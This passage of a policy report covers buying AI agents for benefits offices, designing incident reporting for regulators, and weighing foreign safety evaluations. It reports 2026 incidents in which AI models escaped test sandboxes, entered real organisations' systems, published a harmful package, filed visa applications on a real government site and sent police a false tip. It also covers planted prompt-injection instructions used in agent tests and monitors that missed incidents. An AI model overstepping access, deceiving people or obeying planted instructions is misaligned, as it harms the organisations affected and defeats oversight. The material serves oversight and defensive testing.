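The office should start by describing the task, before any supplier gives a demonstration. Romina Garrido, who coordinated GobLab's work with ChileCompra, told the Open Contracting Partnership that the description of the problem matters more than any particular solution. If a claim depends only on a person's income and a fixed threshold, ordinary software can decide it and the office does not need an agent. For the remaining claims, the office sets permission limits:

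> The agent may approve claims worth up to $400 a month. It may not refuse a claim, change a claimant's bank details or open the records of anyone without a current claim. The office's payment and records systems will enforce these limits.

The clause's last sentence stops a supplier from putting the limits only in the model's instructions. The clause fails if the office's payment system is too old to enforce a limit. The agent should then only draft payments for staff to make. An agent that cannot refuse a claim can still leave it pending for months, so any claim still open after five days should go to a caseworker.

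In the tender, the office asks for India's 19 items, along with the tools the agent uses, the records each tool can change and the name of every firm that supplies a part. It also requires the supplier to copy the full action log every day to storage that the office owns and controls. Because a supplier could meet this requirement with a log that shows only final decisions, the office can attach a sample log for one claim that shows every record opened, every payment ordered, the time and the login used.

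Bid scoring can undo all of this, as Moya's complaint about price suggests. Suppose price counts for 60 points and safeguards for 10, and two bids are equal on everything else. The cheaper bid costs $100,000 and gets 60 points for price, while the other costs $130,000 and gets 46. Even if the cheaper bid gets only 2 points for safeguards and the other gets all 10, the cheaper one wins by 62 to 56. Log ownership and permission limits should therefore be conditions for bidding, so that a supplier can't make up for lacking them with a lower price.

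Strict conditions may leave few bidders. Garrido said many potential suppliers in Chile, even large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements. A tender with only one bidder gives the office little leverage, so it could publish a draft a month early and answer questions.

The next step is a two-month trial in which the agent drafts decisions and caseworkers make them. OEI's *Pliego de Bases y Condiciones* (2026) is a real tender for a pilot of this kind. OEI, an intergovernmental organisation, sought a consultancy to design and pilot an AI system for handling complaints at Chile's education regulator.

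The contract should let the office leave after the trial without penalty, and the original bid should fix the price of the full service. Otherwise a supplier can offer a cheap trial and raise the price once staff depend on the agent. A trial can also become permanent because nobody ends it. To prevent this, the agent's login can expire on the last day of the trial unless a named manager signs an acceptance form.

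### An acceptance test with 100 past claims

The manager should sign only after the agent passes a test, and the office should hold back part of the price until then. Caseworkers can run this test without knowing how the model works.

A clerk uses a spreadsheet to draw 100 closed claims at random from the past year, leaving out any that the supplier has seen. Because some of the original decisions will have been wrong, two experienced caseworkers decide each claim again, separately and without looking at the original decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The agent then processes the same claims in a copy of the office's system that cannot send real money, and the caseworkers compare its decisions and log with their own answers.

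The contract has to define serious errors before the test. For this office, a serious error might be paying someone who is not entitled, getting an amount wrong by more than 10%, exceeding a permission limit or opening an unrelated person's records. A clumsy letter is a minor error. To pass, the agent must make no serious errors and at most five minor ones, and it must complete at least 70 claims without help. The last condition stops an agent from passing by referring every claim to staff.

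A clean result proves less than it seems to. If the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of all claims, its chance of getting through 100 claims without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

The true rate could therefore be as high as 2.95%. If it were any higher, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a close approximation of this limit. At that rate, an office with 2,000 claims a month could see 59 serious errors a month from an agent that made none in the test.

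| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors per 2,000 claims | Chance of none in 100 test claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 61% |
| 1% | 20 | 37% |
| 2% | 40 | 13% |
| 3% | 60 | 5% |

The test reliably identifies bad agents, but it cannot reliably distinguish a fairly good agent from a very good one. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 35% chance if the office allows three. Because repeated attempts weaken the test, the contract should allow at most one retake, with new claims.

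A larger test gives a tighter limit but takes more staff time. If two caseworkers each decide every claim, at ten claims a day, 100 claims take 20 working days of staff time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean claims and about 60 working days. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 claims and 600 working days, which is not feasible for the office.

The 3% limit also applies only to claims like those in the sample. If four of the 100 came from widows or widowers and the agent made no errors on them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 53%. The office should route rare types of claim to staff or test them separately. It can also add a few test claims in which a medical letter contains a planted sentence such as "approve this claim immediately", and score them separately. An agent that follows the planted instruction should fail the test, although one that ignores it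 may still be vulnerable to a more skilful attack.

Moya worried that reassuring assessments would strengthen the case for removing people from decisions altogether. His worry is reasonable, because there could be up to 59 serious errors a month, which is tolerable only if someone can find and correct them.

### Operation and exit

Once the agent is running, the office can learn more by checking 100 randomly chosen claims each month. If staff find no serious errors for six months, those 600 claims lower the upper limit on the serious error rate to about 0.5%. Staff have to restart the count if the agent changes, such as when its model is replaced.

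For this reason the contract needs the clause on model changes. The supplier should give 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or set of instructions, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes, and the office should be able to repeat the test before the change takes effect. The supplier can't give this notice if the company that provides the model changes it without telling them. If that company offers fixed versions of the model, the contract should require the supplier to use one.

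As a backstop, staff can run 20 old claims through the agent each month. If an unannounced update has raised the rate of serious errors to 10%, a monthly test has an 88% chance of showing at least one. If the rate is only 1%, the chance is 18%.

The contract needs to define an incident as well as set a deadline for reporting it, because a supplier that decides what counts as an incident will report few of them. It could require notice within 24 hours whenever the agent exceeds a limit, even if no money is lost, and whenever the same fault appears at another customer. Any penalty should be for late notice, not for the incident itself, since a supplier penalised for every incident it reports has a reason not to report them. For security flaws, CERT-In recommends that suppliers state whether a product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation, and an office can copy these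 categories into its contract.

Audit rights often go unused. The office may have no money for an auditor, or the supplier may have no right to let an auditor examine the provider's model. Setting aside 2% of the contract's value for audits would deal with the first problem. The audit clause should also let the office appoint another public body, such as a small regulator, to inspect the settings and logs. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues suggest that buyers draw technical requirements from the criteria in an audit guide that Ecuador's competition authority wrote for its own AI tools. The guide covers steps from an inventory to a follow-up plan.

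The terms for leaving the contract need as much care. Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays despite poor service or rising prices. With agents, much of that cost comes from replacing staff the office no longer has. If an agent completes 1,400 of an office's 2,000 monthly claims and a caseworker can decide about 200 a month, the office needs about seven more caseworkers on the day it switches the agent off.

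An exit clause should require the vendor to give the office all logs, instructions, settings and test results in formats that other software can read, and to keep the service running at the old price for six months while the office finds a replacement. Even a complete export may be of limited use, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the office should rerun the acceptance test with any replacement. Staff should also decide some simple claims themselves every month so that they don't forget how. They will need that skill sooner if a foreign provider suddenly withdraws the model.

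### Small buyers and pooled purchasing

These clauses work only if suppliers agree to them. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues found only 54 public contracts directly tied to AI in Colombia between 2020 and 2025, worth 67 billion pesos, or roughly $16 million. Losing all of that business would matter little to a large AI company. Public bodies also gave up some of their leverage by awarding 47.8% of the value in 11 contracts without competition, since a supplier with no rival has less reason to accept an unwelcome clause. The researchers suggest that qualified suppliers may be scarce, but they also blame a lack of legal guidance on how to buy AI.

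The count probably misses many systems. The purchasing agency searched its contract database for technical terms such as "chatbot" and "machine learning", so it would not have found an agent that arrived in an update to an accounting package. An office may have signed that contract years earlier, without agents in mind, and no new tender takes place when an update adds one. The search would also miss free tools that employees sign up for on their own, because they involve no purchase.

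A clause in every ordinary software contract would help, adding it at renewal where the contract already exists:

> Any new function that can send messages, change records or move money without an employee carrying out each step will remain switched off until the office approves it in writing.

Large software companies may refuse to change their standard terms for one office. The office's IT staff can still check the settings after each major update and turn such functions off, if the product allows it.

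Pooled purchasing, in which several public bodies buy together, gives them more bargaining power. A supplier that might ignore a $60,000 contract has a reason to negotiate with 12 offices offering a combined $720,000. Pooling also improves the acceptance test. If each of the 12 offices contributes 25 past claims, a clean result on all 300 brings the limit down to 1%, and each office needs only five working days of caseworkers' time. The pooled test works only if every office uses the same version of the agent with the same settings and handles similar claims.

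Joint buying has drawbacks. Twelve offices have to agree on one set of requirements, which may take months, and small local suppliers may be unable to serve them all. If the offices choose a bad supplier, all 12 depend on it, and one faulty update stops benefits in every office. They can reduce that risk by choosing two suppliers and letting each office switch between them, though this splits their bargaining power and test results.

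Chile's draft directive on cloud services, *Recomendaciones para la contratación de servicios en la nube*, refers to an earlier directive with general recommendations for joint purchases. Neither directive is about agents, and there is no record yet of a joint purchase of agents by which to judge the idea.

Offices that cannot agree on a joint purchase can still use the same contract clauses. A supplier would then face the same demands from each office and could prepare the component list and log format once. Chile's standard terms worked this way, though a single resolution was enough to withdraw them for every office. An office that likes a set of standard terms should keep its own copy and write the clauses into its contracts in full, so that they still bind the supplier even if the template is withdrawn.

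## Running an incident reporting system

A benefits office can require its supplier to report incidents, but an AI agent can also harm an organisation that has no contract with the company behind it. Regulators need to hear about those incidents too, and ordinary reporting rules can miss them completely, as India found in October 2026.

### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory, rated critical, about incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent. Several AI providers had told the agency that models they were testing on the internet had gone beyond their assigned tasks, entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including confidential material and personal data. None of the organisations had noticed the access. In every case the provider found it during an internal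 review and disclosed it voluntarily.

The advisory also covers criminals who used freely available agent tools to break into Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found this campaign through its own investigations. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Victims that had only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

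Incidents in a provider's own tests and incidents caused by criminals need different reporting rules. A law can require providers to report, because regulators can find them and they usually have a record of what the model did. Criminals won't report themselves, so reports about them have to come from victims or from an agency that looks for incidents.

The causes were much the same in both. CERT-In blames conventional security lapses, such as exposed passwords and accounts with more access than they needed. A small regulator can warn organisations about these with the security checklists it already has. Detecting the access afterwards is harder. Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis says in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) that an intruder with a working login may not set off an alarm. Acronis sells security products, but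 the Indian cases support his point, because in some of them agents used the same exposed login on separate occasions. Other intruders, including criminals, can use that login too until someone tells the organisation.

CERT-In's account of the disclosed cases doesn't name the providers or give the number of cases. It also covers only providers that searched their records and chose to report what they found, so there may be more cases.

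India already requires organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours. The six hours start when the organisation notices the incident or someone brings it to its attention. These organisations had noticed nothing, so they had missed no deadline, and a shorter deadline or a larger fine would have changed nothing. The providers had the evidence. A reporting system for agents therefore needs a duty on them as well, which might read:

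> A company that tests or operates an AI model must tell the national computer emergency team within 24 hours of finding that the model entered a computer system in this country without the owner's permission. The company must give the owner's name, the dates and the kinds of data the model reached.

A foreign provider may ignore a duty to report incidents. A central bank could put some pressure on it by letting banks buy models only from providers that have agreed to the duty in writing. In a small market, a provider might give up the banks' business rather than agree. It is more likely to agree if many countries use the same wording, since one procedure would then satisfy all of them.

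### What the labs disclosed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had not detected anything.

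That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported it in a follow-up on 9 September, after it had turned up in August while staff gathered records for METR, the private evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which models worked around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one case in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 visa applications. The department processed none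 of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told the organisation | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to reach | 30 July |
| Fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
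| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

The false tip concerned an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted any police resources. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), 81 days after the model sent it. The police criticised the delay.

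Most of those 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. A rule giving the company 72 hours from discovery to report it would have shortened the delay by less than two weeks. To shorten it further, a regulator would have to require providers to look for incidents. If a provider had to review every test with internet access within seven days and report any incident within 72 hours of finding one, the police would have known by 28 July.

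That assumes the review would have caught the tip, and reviews do miss things. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the July incidents and found that one type would have missed the harmful software package, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Providers don't see everything, though they see far more than the organisations their models enter.

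### The White House mandate

The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures with a statement on 9 October. It said AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, add safeguards against a repeat, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The task force called this process "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement.

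The statement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or provide a form. It also leaves open what would happen to a company that failed to report, as Curi and colleagues point out. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) adds that a defence official, Emil Michael, will build the reporting system, and that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. For now the mandate is a demand from powerful officials. That may be enough to make large American companies comply, but another country could not copy it without similar power over those companies.

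It could soon become firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would also create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

The statement includes no direct provision for foreign governments. The task force told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public" and to help affected organisations and "any harmed Americans". An Indian company might count as an entity involved and hear from the provider, but its regulator would have to wait for the company to pass the news on or for a published report. Published reports may not help much. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so a banking supervisor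 in Nairobi could not tell from it whether a Kenyan bank was among them.

If providers have to search their records and write reports for Washington, small regulators elsewhere can benefit indirectly, because sending them the relevant reports takes little extra work. A small regulator can ask for the same report on the day Washington receives it whenever an incident affects an organisation in its country. It should publish one monitored email address for these reports. One of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report was hard to reach, and a national emergency team can often find the right person faster than a company abroad can.

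### What counts and who reports

A regulator can define an incident as an event in which an agent causes harm, or exceeds its authority in a way that could have caused harm. Three US agencies published a narrower definition on 16 October, in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where an outsider's hidden instructions were the primary cause.

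The exclusion makes sense for people who study how models behave, but it would be a mistake for a banking supervisor. A customer loses the same amount of money whether the agent made a bad plan or followed a planted instruction, and the bank may need weeks to find out which happened. The supervisor should collect both kinds of incident and ask about the suspected cause later.

The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident can't. But a small regulator could easily receive more of these reports than it can review. If a bank's payment system rejects 40 oversized payments a month, the control has worked each time, so the bank can send a monthly count instead of separate reports. It should report a near-miss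 individually only when no control worked and luck prevented the harm, such as when an employee happened to glance at the right screen.

The duty to report is easier to enforce with concrete triggers. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Who reports | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent moves money, changes a record or opens personal data beyond its permission limits |
| Deployer | An error by the agent affects more than 50 people, or costs one person more than a month's income |
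| Deployer | Staff stop the agent because of something it did |
| Provider | A model enters a system in the country without the owner's permission, in testing or in use |
| Provider | The provider finds a fault that could make its customers' agents exceed their limits |

The third trigger may make staff hesitate to stop an agent if they know they will then have to file a report. The regulator should therefore keep the first report very short and never treat a stop as evidence of wrongdoing.

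Many of these events also count as cyber incidents or data breaches, so a bank might have to report the same incident to the central bank, the data protection office and the emergency response team. The regulator can add the question "Was an AI agent involved?" to the existing forms and agree with the other agencies to share the answers, instead of creating a fourth reporting channel. Firms may already have the information, since some rules, such as Kenya's draft guidance note, would require them to keep a register of incidents.

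### Six hours or three days

Existing deadlines vary a lot. None of the rules in this table is specific to AI agents, but each would cover some agent incidents.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| India's cyber incident directions, 2022 | The organisation notices the incident or someone tells it | 6 hours |
| Nigeria's Data Protection Act, 2023 | The organisation becomes aware of a data breach likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours |
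| Chile's cybersecurity law, 2024 | An essential service provider learns of an incident with significant effects | 3 hours for an alert, usually 72 hours for an update, 15 days for a final report |
| Brazil's data breach regulation, 2024 | The organisation learns that a serious incident affected personal data | 3 working days, or 6 for small organisations |

India's six-hour deadline suits an attack that is still going on. If agent tools can take a criminal from first access to final damage within hours, a warning that arrives on the third day is too late to protect the next bank. But an organisation knows very little after six hours. A small bank that finds duplicate payments at 2 a.m. on a Saturday may be able to report only that something is wrong and that it has switched the agent off. A six-hour deadline is also no use at the weekend if nobody at the regulator reads the reports until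 Monday.

A 72-hour deadline gives the organisation time to work out whose data the agent opened, which a data protection office needs to know, but 72 hours is too long to wait before warning others.

Chile asks for a little information at first and more later, which is the best model for agents. A small regulator might require a short alert within 24 hours, or within six if the agent is still doing damage, and a full report after 15 days. Brazil gives small organisations extra time, and this is worth copying for the full report. They shouldn't need it for the alert, which should take a firm of any size only a few minutes.

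### A form in two parts

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) supplies a common set of 29 items, of which seven are mandatory. It has no deadline and creates no duty. Its purpose is to let countries compare incidents, which they can't easily do if each invents its own categories. A regulator could use the OECD's items for the full report and keep the alert to seven questions of its own. Here is the alert with an invented bank's answers:

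| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which organisation and which agent? | A Nigerian bank's refund agent |
| What did the agent do? | Paid 90 refunds twice |
| When did it start, and when did staff notice? | 02:10 and 07:45 on 6 March |
| Is it still happening? | No, staff stopped the agent at 07:52 |
| Who has lost what? | The bank, ₦1.8 million |
| Which model and version does the agent use? | As in the supplier's notice of 2 March |
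| Has someone saved the action log? | Yes, at 08:30 |

The sixth answer may be the most useful, because it shows that the supplier announced a new version four days earlier. The last question is included because some agents' logs disappear when the computer restarts, as OpenClaw's do by default.

The alert contains no question about the cause because early explanations are often wrong. On 30 July Anthropic wrote that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning that the models had largely done what the tests told them. On 9 September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic had its own researchers and complete records, yet it needed about six weeks to correct its explanation. A bank is unlikely to identify the cause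 correctly within 24 hours, and a guess on an official form can be hard to withdraw.

The full report should explain what caused the incident. The US guidance calls for reconstructing what the agent did, analysing the root cause and strengthening controls before the system resumes work. For the refund agent, the regulator could ask for an extract from the action log, an explanation of which limit or check should have prevented the double payments, and proof that it was fixed before the agent restarted. The regulator should accept later corrections to the report without penalty.

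### Protecting those who report

A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information helps prevent the next incident but is equally valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Fining banks or suppliers for each incident they report would therefore discourage reporting.

The US task force seems to have reached the same conclusion. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting. The post dates the task force's meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also says it was on a Thursday, so its details may be unreliable. If the post is right, officials moved from threats to incentives in about five weeks.

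Blanket immunity would go too far, since a careless bank could report the same fault every month and never pay for it. A narrower promise might be:

> The regulator will not fine a firm for an incident that the firm reports on time, describes honestly and fixes. This protection applies once for each fault. Customers keep their right to compensation.

Fines for late or hidden reports then provide the deterrent. The promise binds only the regulator that makes it, so a bank will want to know whether the data protection office or the police could use the report against it. The agencies should agree on this in writing. They should also check whether a freedom of information law could force them to release a firm's report.

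The person who notices an incident may be a junior clerk or a contractor whose manager would prefer to keep quiet. A direct line to the regulator helps, but the people who use it need legal protection from dismissal.

### Why more reports need not mean more incidents

Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in a country in one year. Organisations detect 20% of them, which is 200, and report half of those. The regulator therefore receives

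1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 100 reports.

The next year it receives 200. A newspaper will probably write that AI incidents have doubled, and a minister may ask what went wrong. But several quite different changes would produce the same number:

| What changed | Incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Agents cause twice as many incidents | 2,000 | 20% | 50% | 200 |
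| Firms keep better logs | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Firms trust the promise of protection | 1,000 | 20% | 100% | 200 |
| Agents become safer, and firms detect and report more | 800 | 40% | 62.5% | 200 |

In the last row, the country has a fifth fewer incidents but twice as many reports. Reports can also fall without any drop in incidents. If the regulator starts fining every firm that reports, and the share of incidents reported drops from 50% to 25%, it will receive 50 reports and may believe its fines have made agents safer.

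The Indian cases are an extreme example of the same calculation. Affected organisations cannot report incidents they don't detect, however honest they are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 incidents are of this kind. If providers find and report 30 of them, the regulator gains 30 reports that it could not have got by requiring affected organisations to report.

To find out what a rise in reports means, the regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on them. Inspectors could take a random sample of action logs each year and look for incidents themselves. If they find 25 and firms had reported three of them, firms are reporting about 12% of incidents, so a year with 100 reports probably had about 830 incidents. If the next year's sample also contains 25 incidents but firms had reported six, the reporting rate is 24%, and 200 reports would again mean about 830 incidents. The rise would then probably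 be due to better reporting.

A sample this small gives only a very rough estimate. With three out of 25, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 31%, which puts the total between about 320 and 3,900 incidents. The inspectors would also miss anything the logs don't record. A few years of samples would give a better estimate, but even one is enough to show an official that 100 reports don't mean there were only 100 incidents.

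Other clues are easier to gather. If firms are detecting more incidents, they should discover them sooner after they start, and many of the additional reports should concern small losses. If serious losses also double and customer complaints rise with them, the agents are probably causing more harm.

### Handling 200 reports in the time for 100

If staff spend ten hours on each incident report, 100 reports take 1,000 hours. That is a quarter of the 4,000 hours that the hypothetical team of five specialists has left after reviews. At that rate, 200 reports would take 2,000 hours, more hours than a single specialist works in a year. An agency that wants more reports therefore has to spend less time on most of them.

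An officer without specialist training can sort each alert in half an hour by asking three questions. Is the agent still causing harm? Has anyone suffered a serious loss, or have many people suffered a small one? Do other firms use the same model or the same vendor's agent? If the answer to any of these is yes, the officer sends the alert to a specialist.

| Step | Reports | Hours each | Total hours |
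|---|---|---|---|
| An officer sorts every alert | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Specialists investigate the serious ones | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Specialists check a random sample of the rest | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,000 |

The serious cases get twice as much time as before, and the total is still 1,000 hours. The random sample is necessary because the officer relies on each firm's own description, and a firm may describe a serious incident as a minor fault. If two of the ten are serious, the three questions aren't working well enough.

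Staff enter the other 150 reports in a spreadsheet that lists the model, version, kind of agent and kind of harm for each. Once a month someone sorts it by model, because five banks that each report a trivial fault after the same update may matter more than one bank that reports a large loss.

### Feedback and publication

Firms soon stop reporting carefully if the regulator never responds. The regulator should acknowledge each alert within a day and tell the firm when it closes the case. After a criminal attack, it should also call the firm again within a few days, because the victims in India that had made incomplete repairs soon suffered larger attacks.

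The most valuable feedback goes to firms that have not reported anything. Suppose two banks report double refunds after the same model update, and the regulator's list of deployments shows 11 more banks using that model. The regulator can write to all 11 that afternoon, describe the fault and ask them to check the previous night's refunds, without naming the two banks that reported it. This works only if the regulator has kept its list up to date.

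A quarterly public summary is usually enough. It can give the number of reports by sector, the kinds of harm, the usual causes and the fixes that worked. Next to the totals, the regulator should publish its estimate of under-reporting and how uncertain that estimate is. It should not rank firms by how many incidents they report, because the firm with the best detection would rank worst.

Deciding whether to name firms is harder. Publishing a name can expose a weakness before it is fixed, and it discourages other firms from reporting. CERT-In described the Indian cases in general terms, which was enough to warn other organisations about the lapses behind them. But people whose records a model has read may need to know which company held them, and CERT-In didn't say in its account whether anyone had told them. A sensible rule is for the regulator to keep firms anonymous in the statistics but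 require them to tell people directly when those people could lose money, need to change a password or have a right to compensation. If a firm hasn't done so by the time its full report is due, the regulator can publish its name.

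## Relying on foreign evaluation bodies

Testing can reveal a fault before an agent reaches customers, whereas incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. A regulator with one or two specialists cannot test every model its banks use, but state-backed safety institutes, mostly in richer countries, already test some of them. A small regulator can use their work through reliance, which means treating another authority's assessment as evidence while keeping responsibility for its own decision.

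Suppose a Kenyan bank wants an agent to handle refund requests in Kiswahili. The agent's supplier sends the regulator a foreign evaluation report in which the underlying model did well, and the regulator has to work out how much of the report applies to the bank's agent.

### What a safety institute measures

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests some models before companies release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

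To evaluate a model, testers define the ability or behaviour they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, run the model and score the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside testers, distinguishes two ways this can fail. A test lacks construct validity if it doesn't measure what the testers say it measures, and external validity if its results don't hold in real use. A set of exam questions about banking might measure knowledge well but be a poor guide to how an agent treats an angry customer.

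The guide mainly covers capability tests, which measure what a model can do. Testers often try to draw out the model's best performance, for example by rewording a prompt until the model stops refusing or misunderstanding it. This makes sense for finding out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but a bank supervisor usually cares more about how an agent behaves in ordinary use. The guide leaves out evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and how easily an attacker can get around its safeguards. It also leaves out tests of agents and advice on interpreting results.

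When a supplier says that a model "passed", the regulator should ask what that means. It could mean that the model was good at a useful task, was bad at a dangerous one, or refused to help a criminal.

### The network and its test of agents

The institutes cooperate through the network that published the guide. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs to the network.

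The new name goes with a focus on the science of measurement. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network has published three joint tests, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines all of them. In a pilot in late 2024, a model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second test, in February 2025, gave two chat models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

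Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate set on cybersecurity. For the first set, the institutes took most tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes then translated the English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools.

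In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file that contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky, such as a request to send information to a person who shared a name with several other contacts.

Two models acted as agents and two more as automated judges. Human annotators also labelled each agent's actions from start to finish. The pass rates below come from the human labels, and the last three rows are calculated from the Kenyan institute's counts.

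| | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Range across languages | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |
| Average | 46% | 23% |
| Kiswahili, all tasks | 51% | 20% |
| Kiswahili, malicious user | 33% | 13% |
| Kiswahili, planted instruction | 79% | 32% |
| Kiswahili, innocent but risky request | 72% | 28% |

These rates are low, but a failure didn't always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not operate a tool. Seah and colleagues aimed more to learn how to test agents than to rank models, and they report a single run for each combination of model and language. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about eight points in either direction, so the larger model's 51% in Kiswahili doesn't show that it is safer in Kiswahili than in other languages.

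Results in the smaller categories are fragile. The larger model resisted planted fraud instructions in all 13 Kiswahili tasks, but in only four of the 13 in English and one in Mandarin. In the Kenyan section of the report, the model is described as highly effective in this category, but a translation fault or a more generous annotator could also have produced the Kiswahili result.

The automated judges did worse than people. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In Kiswahili, their disagreement rates averaged about 40%, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would produce. When the judges disagreed with the annotators, they were usually too lenient. For example, both judged a request to move money out of stolen accounts to be harmless. A regulator should give little weight to an automated score in a language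 where nobody has compared the judge with native speakers.

Kenya first labelled and analysed Kiswahili answers, and in a later exercise it also wrote tasks. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so a lack of money may not be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, the public record doesn't show that Kenya's institute could repeat the test for its central bank when a new model comes out.

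### From a test abroad to an agent at home

For the Kenyan bank, a good foreign result is strong evidence only if the testers used the same model version and language, gave the agent similar tools and permissions, tested it with similar users, and checked for the harms that matter locally.

A regulator can't check the model version here, although it is in principle the easiest thing to check, because the joint report identifies the models only as A and B. The larger model passed twice as many tasks as the smaller one, so a regulator can infer little about the bank's model from another model's results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. Even if the joint report named the models, its results may be out of date, since the exercise took place in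 July 2025 and the bank's supplier has probably changed versions since.

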